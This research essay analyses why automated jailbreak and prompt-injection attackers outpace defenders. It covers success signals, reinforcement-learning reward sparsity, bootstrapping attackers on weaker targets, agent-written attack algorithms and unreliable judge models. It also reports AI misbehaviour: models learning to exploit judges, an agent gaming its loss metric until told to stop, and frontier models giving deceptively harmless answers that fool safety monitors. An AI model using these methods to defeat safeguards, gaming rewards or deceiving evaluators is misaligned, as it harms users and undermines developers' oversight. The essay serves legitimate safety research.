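# Cheap Success Signals for Jailbreak Attackers and the Generalization Demanded of Defenders

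## What feedback do jailbreak attackers and defenders each learn from?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for committing a crime. People write jailbreaks by hand or use programs to search for them. So far this automation seems to have helped attackers more than defenders, possibly because the two sides get different feedback. An attacker's program can send an attempt and have a second model judge within seconds whether the reply is harmful. A developer can't establish that a model is safe with any single test, because a blocked attempt shows only that this attempt failed.

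Attackers are ahead of defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both human experts and attack algorithms can consistently get past the safeguards on frontier systems (the most capable models), and cites a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against 19 AI systems in production. It also reports that developers have significantly raised the effort this takes. The attackers' lead therefore depends partly on how much effort an attack requires, and an explanation based on feedback also has to account for the rise in that effort.

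### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the usual defences

Developers add refusal to a model after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, and both steps help to curb harmful output, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). Refusal training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers can also add a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adversarial training, in which developers create attacks themselves and train the model to resist them.

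A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, that diverts the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the intentions of the model's designer, and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the intentions of the user. Usage varies, and NIST also speaks of "direct prompt injection" when the user is the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes what appears to be the same 60,000-exploit competition as one in prompt injection, so that figure is at best indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

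### How researchers count a success

The second model in the attacker's loop is a judge model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function J that takes a request and a response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it doesn't. The paper also defines a function s for the verdict of an ideal expert, which is what researchers care about, though they can only compute J.

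Attack success rate is the average of J over a set of tests, but researchers average over different things. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of responses to attacks that the judge marks as violating. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of requests on which at least one of up to K attempts succeeds. If an attacker tries 10 requests 20 times each and gets one harmful answer per request, the success rate is 5% when counted by response and 100% when counted by request.

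Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and found that plainly worded harmful requests drew unsafe responses 11.08% of the time, even without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks raised the rate to 18.65%, so their net effect accounts for only about two fifths of the higher figure.

### Why a checkable score makes a task easy to automate

Attackers have good reason to want a score that a program can compute, because such scores have been useful elsewhere in AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reward is verifiable when a program can compute it and it is hard to earn without doing the task. For example, a program can run the model's code against unit tests, small checks that compare an output with the right answer, and give the reward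 if they pass. A proof checker does the same job for formal mathematics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both examples and attributes their advantage to having no learned reward model whose errors the training could exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) similarly notes that flattery does not work on a program that checks whether tests pass.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei generalizes this into a rule that the ease of training an AI to solve a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training is easier when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality with little noise, and the score ranks attempts instead of just passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), adds that the environment must be resettable so that a new attempt can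 start.

Searching for jailbreaks meets most of these conditions. A new conversation resets the target, queries can run in parallel, and a judge can grade a reply on a scale. The search falls short on agreement and noise, because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the judge is itself a learned model that an attack can fool. So the attacker's usual reward isn't strictly verifiable. The reward is closer to verifiable when the target is an agent that acts through software tools. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker largely on whether the agent had carried out a forbidden action, which a program could check.

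### One input that works, against every input that might

The attacker needs to find one input that makes the model reply harmfully. The defender needs the model to reply harmlessly to every input that anyone might send, and to keep answering harmless requests. Without that last condition the defender's task would be trivial, since, as Maple and colleagues remark, a system that does nothing is vacuously safe. But every blunt fix causes false refusals, where the model refuses or a classifier blocks a harmless request. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, finds the same asymmetry in how researchers assess each other's papers: "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential."

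Defenders face the same limitation as programmers who rely on unit tests. A test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, as *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, so code can pass every test and still be wrong on the others. Programmers can instead write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and have a verifier prove that the code meets it. A defender could also earn a verifiable reward, given a specification for "gives no harmful help" and a verifier able to handle a language model. But *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, argues that general-purpose language models have no single well-defined task to secure, which makes the problem harder to define and to solve. Without a specification, the defender has to rely on tests that cover only some inputs.

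A test suite can also mislead developers about what to fix. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined families of attacks with adjustable settings and found that the best single setting failed on some requests where other settings of the same attack succeeded. A developer who patches only the failures found with the best setting leaves those other vulnerabilities unfixed.

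Wei distinguishes ordinary machine learning, which aims at good performance on unseen cases, from searches where only one problem matters, such as looking for a better solution to a particular geometry problem. In such a search, the solution doesn't need to work for anything else. An attacker who wants one harmful answer is running this kind of search. The defender must handle unseen cases, and an opponent chooses them. This is why Nasr and colleagues want defences tested against adaptive attacks, which an attacker develops against the particular defence, and put little trust in tests that use static attacks, which predate the defence and stay unchanged.

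The contrast is weaker for an attacker who wants a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many different harmful requests, because that attacker also has to generalize. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of finding one. The attacker it models screens candidates cheaply, tests the survivors on about a hundred further samples, and accepts a candidate that works on at least 75% of them. Even this attacker can therefore accept a method that fails on a quarter of requests, while a defence that failed that often would count as broken.

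### Two hundred attempts

Suppose a defence blocks each attempt with probability 0.99, and suppose the attempts are independent. All of 200 attempts fail with probability 0.99^200, about 0.13, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This chance rises with more attempts, even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed than the one before.

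The same arithmetic is discouraging for defenders. Suppose a developer makes 200 test attempts and the defence blocks them all. If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success, all 200 would still fail about 6% of the time, so the test doesn't rule out that rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Yet against a defence that weak, another 200 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success. This also assumes that real attackers draw their attempts from the same pool as the developer, which they have no reason to do.

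Repetition matters in practice too. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model, 100 times each, unchanged. Half of the requests eventually succeeded according to a judge model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were, and all of them did according to a crude check for missing refusal phrases. None of the same unaltered requests had succeeded by either measure in the study's main benchmark, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety. For prompt injections, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found in developers' own figures that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would need only about a 7% chance of success to produce that rate.

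However, assuming independence can make these estimates too high or too low. One source of error is that requests differ in difficulty. If half of them yield with probability 0.02 per attempt and the other half never yield, the average is still 0.01 per attempt, but 200 attempts succeed on about 49% of requests instead of 87%. If 1% of requests always work and the rest never do, 200 attempts succeed on no more requests than a single attempt does. The 50% that Nguyen and colleagues measured could come from a weakness of about 0.7% per try shared by all requests, or from a larger weakness in half of them and none in the others. These cases call for different repairs, but the aggregate figure isn't enough to distinguish them.

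How much attackers gain from repeated tries also depends on the kind of attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, against the same defence, one kind of attack went from about 35% success on a single try to 97% when it used all its allowed tries, while another went only from about 1.5% to 6%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that when attempts built on one another, successes came early and further refinement brought diminishing returns.

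But if a failed attempt gives the attacker some information about what to try next, p rises as the search goes on, and the attacker may need far fewer than 200 attempts. An attacker who merely repeats a request uses the success signal to know when to stop. The feedback explanation is about attackers who learn from the signal and use it to choose their next attempt.

### What has to be true for feedback to explain the lead

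The explanation holds only if the attacker's signal is reliable. Judge models make mistakes, and a program that optimizes against one may learn to elicit responses that the judge scores as successful but that contain nothing harmful.

The argument that feedback favors attackers also requires the defender's signal to be worse, which isn't obvious. A developer can run the same judge on the same attempts, and every attack that gets through is a new training example. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that its makers built partly to improve robustness. They used self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train together and each earns rewards for beating the other. However, the developer lacks a signal about attacks that nobody has tried yet, and how far training on known attacks makes up for that is an empirical question.

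Even if attackers get better feedback than defenders, something else might explain their lead. Zhang attributes it to incentives, noting that attack papers outnumber defence papers by 1.24 to 1 among the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security, and that defences have to meet a stricter standard. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that expert humans, working by creative trial and error, routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. This is a bigger problem for the feedback explanation, because people also get immediate feedback by reading the model's replies, but far less of it than a program does. If the amount of feedback were the main source of the attackers' advantage, automated attacks should already have been outperforming people.

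## How does an automated attacker learn from a success signal?

A person attacking by hand can read a refusal and often guess what to change. A program needs a substitute for that guess, and how fast it improves depends on how much information it gets from each attempt. Nasr and colleagues describe attacks on language models, including those by people, as a four-step loop in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the target's response to each, selects the most promising, and updates whatever generates the next candidates. A search program updates its stored pool of past attempts, while a person forms a better idea of what works. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is itself a language model, and the update changes its weights (the numbers that determine what it writes), so what it learns on one request can carry over to others.

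The loop can sometimes succeed in few rounds. Nasr and colleagues ran a search program for prompt injections against four models with no added defence, allowing it 800 queries per case. In successful cases, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 58 across the models. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

### How much an attacker learns from one attempt

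Attackers get the most information from a numerical loss. An attacker who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words can calculate this loss, which measures how unlikely the model is to write a given text. Nearly any edit to the input changes the loss, so the attacker learns something even when the model refuses every time. An attacker who has the model's files can also estimate which edits should lower the loss before trying them.

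Attackers who see only the model's replies can have a judge model score each reply, for example from 1 to 10. The score is coarser and noisier than a loss, but unlike a yes/no verdict, it distinguishes a flat refusal from a partial answer.

A program that checks what an agent did, as in the experiments of Nellessen and Kachman, also gives the attacker only a yes or a no, so an agent that almost complied counts the same as one that refused outright. Whether this check is more useful than a judge's verdict depends on how often the judge is wrong. An attacker learns least when it finds out only whether a safety classifier blocked an input. That result doesn't show how close a blocked attempt came, or whether the model gave any harmful help when an input got through.

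Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured part of this ranking. They write I for the information, in bits, that an attacker gets from one query about whether the attack succeeds. They prove that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of failing needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. With ε at 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. An attacker who gets 0.01 bits per query therefore needs at least 660 queries, and one who gets 0.1 bits needs at least 66. In tests on seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the absolute numbers may not hold for current models.

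The same experiments included attackers that kept rewording a request without using the replies. More information did not consistently help them, which is partly true by construction because they ignored it. Still, this means a richer signal makes attacks easier only for an attacker that learns from it.

A more informative signal doesn't always guide an attacker better. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks guided by a loss are still unreliable on language models, because text changes in whole words and a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. They generally recommend attacks that work on the text directly.

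### Why attackers learn little from rare successes

A yes/no answer provides the most information, one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. If the success rate is 1 in 1,000, the answer provides about 0.011 bits on average, because an attacker who always guessed "no" would nearly always be right.

This matters a great deal for attackers that learn by reinforcement learning. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, the attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the training program calculates an advantage for each attempt:

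advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Learning to Inject* (2026) used this formula to train an attacker for prompt injection.

Suppose the attacker makes 32 attempts, earning a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.17. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so training pushes the attacker strongly towards the attempt that worked. But if all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from them. (Programs avoid dividing zero by zero by adding a small constant or by skipping the group.)

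Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with yes/no rewards the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts. For k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.17 for one success in 32, and zero for no successes. A single success in 32 attempts therefore gives the attacker about a third of the largest possible update.

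The problem is getting that first success. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a group of 32 contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^32 ≈ 0.03,

so about 97% of groups are wasted. Larger groups help only in proportion to their cost, and the attacker would need 693 attempts per group to have an even chance of a success. If the attacker instead keeps trying until it has at least one success and one failure, a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 1,000 attempts when p is 1 in 1,000, but only about 10 when p is 1 in 10.

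Rare rewards are a problem for someone who wants to train an attacker that succeeds reliably on many requests, or whose attempts against a target all fail. They may not be a problem for an attacker who needs only one success.

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write prompt injections against two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, using a yes/no reward. When they trained it directly against either model, every attempt failed, so the reward gave it nothing to learn from, and its success rate was still 0% at the end. They then trained the same small model with the same algorithm on easier targets until some of its attempts worked on the harder ones. After that, it learned to succeed within ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases against one model and 45.0% against the other.

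The choice of easier target also mattered. In one comparison, the attacker reached 87.5% after starting on a well-chosen target, but only 1.4% after starting on one too weak to prepare it for the next. Other researchers had already used a similar approach for jailbreaks. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) began training against deliberately weakened versions of the target, and *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used weakened models to make rewards more frequent. A developer who reduces untrained attackers' success rate to zero therefore removes their signal only until they find an easier model to practise on.

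An attacker can learn something even when every attempt in a group fails. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed reference value, so that training pushes the attacker away from all the failed attempts. On average, this raises the chance of a later success. However, the proof assumes that the success rate is above zero and that training can change it. The push is also proportional to the success rate's sensitivity to training, which is probably very low for an attacker that rarely succeeds.

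### How partial credit fills the gap

The simpler solution is to score some failures higher than others. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a judge model rates several aspects of the target's reply from 0 to 10, and a program combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose four attempts all fail, but two score 0 and two score 0.1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two outright failures and two outright successes would produce the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. A slight difference between failures can therefore drive learning as strongly as the difference between failure and success.

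*Learning to Inject* adds another source of partial credit by comparing each new attempt with the best one so far. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) also uses graded scores to keep some variation within each group, and drops groups with almost no variation.

*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training robots, proves that every group of attempts is informative if the quality score is continuous. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker working in groups of 32 would then need 32 attempts for each useful update instead of about 1,000. But the paper points out that when every attempt has failed, training appears to improve only what the quality score measures. If partial credit has little to do with success, the attacker will get better at something else. And if the difference between 0 and 0.1 is only noise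 in the judge's ratings, the formula amplifies it as much as it would a real difference.

Search programs also need a score that separates near misses from complete failures. Nasr and colleagues remark that with a yes/no score their search would have been close to random, since nothing would have shown which failures were promising. They gave the program the target's replies and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate model. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the attacker's scores against one defence stayed low until it found a few attempts that partly worked, and then rose sharply, as one would expect if it had received very little signal before then. Against other defences, the scores rose more gradually.

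When Nellessen and Kachman removed a judge's partial credit in a February 2026 experiment, success on held-out tasks fell from 67.0% to 58.5%. Two features of the experiment weaken this as evidence for partial credit. The judge rated how coherent the attacker's strategy was, regardless of whether the attack came close to succeeding. Also, one attacker trained on conversations of several turns and the other on single messages. In a separate comparison, that difference alone accounted for about four percentage points of peak success, or half of the gap.

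The untrained attacker had succeeded 1.7% of the time on the held-out tasks, so most of the improvement from training remained when the researchers removed the judge's partial credit. To keep rewards from being too rare, they chose training tasks on which an untrained attacker already succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. At those rates, a group of 16 attempts, the size they used, has a 63% to 97% chance of containing at least one success. A yes/no reward seems to be enough when successes are fairly common, and partial credit probably matters most when they aren't. The main training run took about 156 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a small research group.

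Guo and colleagues also found a problem that partial credit doesn't solve. An attacker tends to repeat near-copies of whatever first worked, which makes it less useful for finding many different weaknesses.

### From models that write tests to agents that write the search

Researchers have automated more of the loop over time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test inputs for another, and they already tried reinforcement learning. In 2023, other researchers introduced two approaches that relied on very different feedback. One used a numerical loss to guide its search, and a run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, according to Nasr and colleagues. The other had a language model read the target's replies and revise its attempts accordingly, and the title of Chao and colleagues' paper on it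 gives a figure of "twenty queries". The two figures come from different set-ups and aren't directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that an attacker that can read learns a lot from a written reply that a single number would not capture.

By 2025, researchers including Guo and colleagues were using reinforcement learning to store what an attacker had learned in its weights, so it didn't have to start again on each request. People still designed the program that ran the loop, but in 2026 researchers began giving that job to AI agents as well.

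*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack methods, the results of each, and a script that scored any new method by its loss within a fixed compute budget. An agent wrote a method, ran the script, looked at the result and tried again, for about 100 rounds. The best new method beat all the earlier ones, and its loss was about a tenth of what they reached when standard software tuned their settings. Since the script needed access to the models' internals, this approach only works on models whose files the attacker has.

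The new methods also worked outside the task that the agents had been optimizing for. During development, the agents' score was easy to obtain because it came from an artificial exercise on small models. The researchers then tried the best methods against a much larger model that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Two of the agents' methods succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method.

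The agents depended heavily on earlier human work, though. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a lowest training loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 without it. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Even without the library, the agents had one earlier method and internet access, which Opus used to find another published method. The comparison therefore probably understates how much they relied on other people's ideas.

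Panfilov and colleagues also found that most of the improvements came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. The two best agents, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. New ideas were rare and mostly concerned how to get a stalled search moving again.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) found something similar with a less detailed signal. Its agent also rewrote the attack program, but the score came mainly from the majority verdict of three judge models, with less credit for variety and coverage. The agent needed no access to the targets' internals. The full run, which produced two sets of 200 attacks, cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

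In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1, the researchers varied how much of the program the agent could change. When it could only adjust numerical settings, attacks succeeded 46% of the time in the later rounds. The rate rose to 64% when it could also add new strategies to the library, and to 79% when it could rewrite anything. The agent used much of this full freedom to recombine existing ideas, writing eight new components that fused two or more of the techniques the researchers had supplied at the start.

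Both studies suggest that a measurable goal makes it easier to automate recombining existing methods than inventing new ones. An agent can use a score to compare hundreds of finished combinations without understanding why one is better, but the score does little to help it think of an approach that isn't in the library. Recombination was still enough to beat every earlier method in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, so the lack of new ideas offers defenders little reassurance. That lack may also partly explain why skilled people were still ahead of automated attacks in 2025.

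The limit may not last. Panfilov and colleagues partly attribute it to their set-up, in which an agent could test only complete attack runs and had no good way to explore a half-formed idea. Newer models have also replaced the agents in both studies. The agents did show some unwanted inventiveness. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a way to lower its loss without producing a better attack method, and the researchers had to tell it to stop.

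## How reliable is a judge model's verdict that an attack worked?

An attacker that relies on a judge model searches for replies that the judge will flag as harmful. This often works well enough, but a judge sometimes flags a harmless reply, and the search program cannot detect the error. How much these errors matter depends on how often judges make them and on what the attacker wants from the reply.

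### What people found when they checked the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judge models' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and tried five kinds of attack on four open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. People rated the responses from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. They also ran four published judges on the same responses.

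One comparison used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than that. When the attacker asked for harmful content in plain words, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

A judge that gives scores could do badly just because its cut-off is in the wrong place. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it accurate.

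Using several judges together didn't solve the problem. On some requests, nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict. When all the other judges had misread a response, the remaining one also did much worse than usual, which suggests that they share blind spots.

These figures describe unusually hard cases, though, because people labelled only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This screening removed the flat refusals, which are easy to recognize and make up most of what attacks produce. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals, and a judge gets all of those right but only half of the other 50. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but if those 50 are evenly split between harmful and harmless, half of the responses it flags may still be harmless. The audit makes judges look worse than they are in general, but it is still relevant to an attacker,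 who cares about the flagged responses.

The March 2026 version of the paper also contradicts itself. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher rating. If so, people agreed with only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags, rather than 78%. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy across all requests as 57% in one place and 53% in another, but the difference matters little because both are close to chance. One passage puts the number of labels at 6,442, but the researchers' own 2,370 labels and the 4,272 from a labelling service add up to 6,642. The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* on the ICML 2026 conference website also gives 6,642, but it doesn't settle the other two discrepancies.

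*Judge Reliability Harness*, a set of tests from the research organisation RAND, examined four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable across all of them. Changes to formatting, wording or length were enough to cause errors.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors

A judge's precision is the share of the responses it flags that really are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it to correct attack success rates:

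corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision.

If a judge marks 90% of attacks as successful and its precision is 0.3, the corrected success rate is 27%. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. Best-of-N can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the response that a judge considers most harmful, so it has many chances to produce a response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful.

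The correction leaves out the successes that the judge missed. Recall is the share of truly harmful responses that a judge flags. The responses that are both flagged and harmful make up a share equal to reported rate × precision, and also to true rate × recall, so

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

With a recall of 0.9, the true rate in the example is 30% rather than 27%. The audit can't measure recall, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe. Recall may also vary a lot. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that small changes that left a response just as harmful raised a judge's rate of missed harm by as much as 0.24. A developer who relies on such a judge may conclude that a model is robust because the judge missed successful attacks.

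Several flagged responses to the same request are better evidence than one that the attack worked. If the judge has a precision of 0.3 and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the judge consistently misclassifies responses on a topic, since all five flags could then come from the same error.

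A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on the target model. If a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its flags are correct on a weak model that gives harmful responses half the time. On a stronger model that gives them 1 time in 100, only about 15% of the same judge's flags are correct. Precision measured on an easy target will therefore overstate success on a hard one, and a better defence makes the attacker's signal less reliable as well as rarer.

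### How a search turns rare errors into false successes

Repeated attempts give a judge more chances to be wrong, just as they give a defence more chances to fail. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of refusals. In 1,000 failed attempts, the probability of at least one false success is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

again assuming that errors are independent. In 10,000 failed attempts a false success is almost certain, and the expected number is 10. To keep the chance of even one below 5% over 10,000 attempts, the judge could make no more than about one error in 195,000. An attacker that stops at its first flagged reply may therefore stop with nothing. Lenient checking may also explain much of the gap between the 50% and 100% success rates that Nguyen and colleagues got by repeating requests.

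An attacker that learns from a judge's verdicts may also learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn the reward without doing the task. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies it using judges that grade mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone curly bracket as a correct solution. To predict which flaw a model would exploit first, the paper multiplies how often the untrained model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepted it.

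For example, if a model writes 256 responses per training step, a type of empty answer that appears in 2% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts half the time earns about 2.6 rewards per step. A type that appears in 0.5% of responses and is accepted 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The model should learn the more common type first, even though the judge catches it more often. Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs, and in 12 of them the model learned to exploit the judge. They correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone gave the right answer in 6.

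A more accurate judge was not always harder to exploit. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the kind of empty answer the model was producing. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this weakness, because most answers in an accuracy test aren't of that kind.

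Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted empty answer was often the only rewarded attempt in its group and so received a large advantage. An attacker facing a well-defended model is in much the same position. If the judge wrongly marks one of 32 failed attempts as a success, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a lone genuine success.

This comparison is an inference, because the experiment was on mathematics rather than jailbreaks. The model almost never wrote empty answers on its own (19 in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added them to its training examples to produce the effect. Without these additions, it didn't learn to exploit the judge within 300 steps. This suggests that an attacker learns to hack the reward only if it already finds the judge's weak points by chance fairly often.

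A program can also exploit a judge by rewriting a prompt, without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that found which keywords a judge scored highly and rewrote the prompt so that every answer was wrapped in boilerplate containing them. This raised the scores without adding meaning. The developers had tuned the judge on a small sample, where its verdicts matched people's 80% of the time, but on the full set of software projects they matched only 51.9% of the time. Developers face the same risk when they use a learned reward model to train a model to be safe. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a flawed reward model a potential single point of failure.

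The direct evidence of judge hacking in jailbreak searches is mixed. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, JailJudge had its lowest AUROC, 0.48, on an attack that used a judge's verdicts as its reward. People also rated responses from late in the attacks as no more harmful than early ones. But the judges' scores didn't consistently rise either, as they should have if the attacks were getting better at fooling them. A simpler explanation is that the initial screening had removed most refusals, so the data could not show attacks getting better at overcoming refusal. The paper's appendix suggests that attacks mainly overcome refusal and don't make the resulting content more harmful.

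### Harmful-looking text, useful text and completed actions

Judges are best suited to an attacker who only wants text that looks harmful, perhaps to embarrass a developer or score well on a benchmark. Even the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* measure something similar, because the labellers rated whether the model complied. Malicious code that wouldn't run could therefore count as harmful, so the corrected success rates include some answers that would be useless to a criminal.

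Usefulness is much harder to measure, because checking a dangerous answer takes expertise that most attackers and judges lack. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They trained or instructed models to treat school mathematics or biology as forbidden, used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

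jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak, counting only the questions the model answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, original accuracy on school mathematics was 93.9%, and the worst jailbreak had a tax of 91%, which left an accuracy of about 8%. This jailbreak kept rewriting the request until a judge model accepted the result, so the attacker would have counted successes even though most of the answers were wrong. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, with mathematics questions reworded to sound dangerous, two jailbreaks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

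The accuracy that models lose when jailbroken seems to be shrinking. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five biology and science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost only 7.7%. The researchers explain that weaker models often failed to follow the more complicated jailbreaks at all. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under one automated attack that gets past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

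Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different jailbreaks, and most of those in the Anthropic study came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported results for the one that worked best for each jailbreak and benchmark. Finding the best one requires an answer key, but an attacker could do this by practising on public benchmarks. The tax was higher on questions that need more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task, even for a version of Opus 4.6. An attacker who gets past a strong model's refusals can therefore expect mostly correct answers to factual questions, but should be less confident about long pieces of work.

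*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models deliberately respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly incorrect or harmless in practice. These responses fooled every output-based monitor tested. More capable models were better at this deception, although capability didn't predict which models would use it. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detected it reliably. A developer can run a probe on its own model, but an attacker who sees only the replies can't. So a low jailbreak tax on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a dangerous question honestly, and an attacker's judge is unlikely to detect a dishonest answer.

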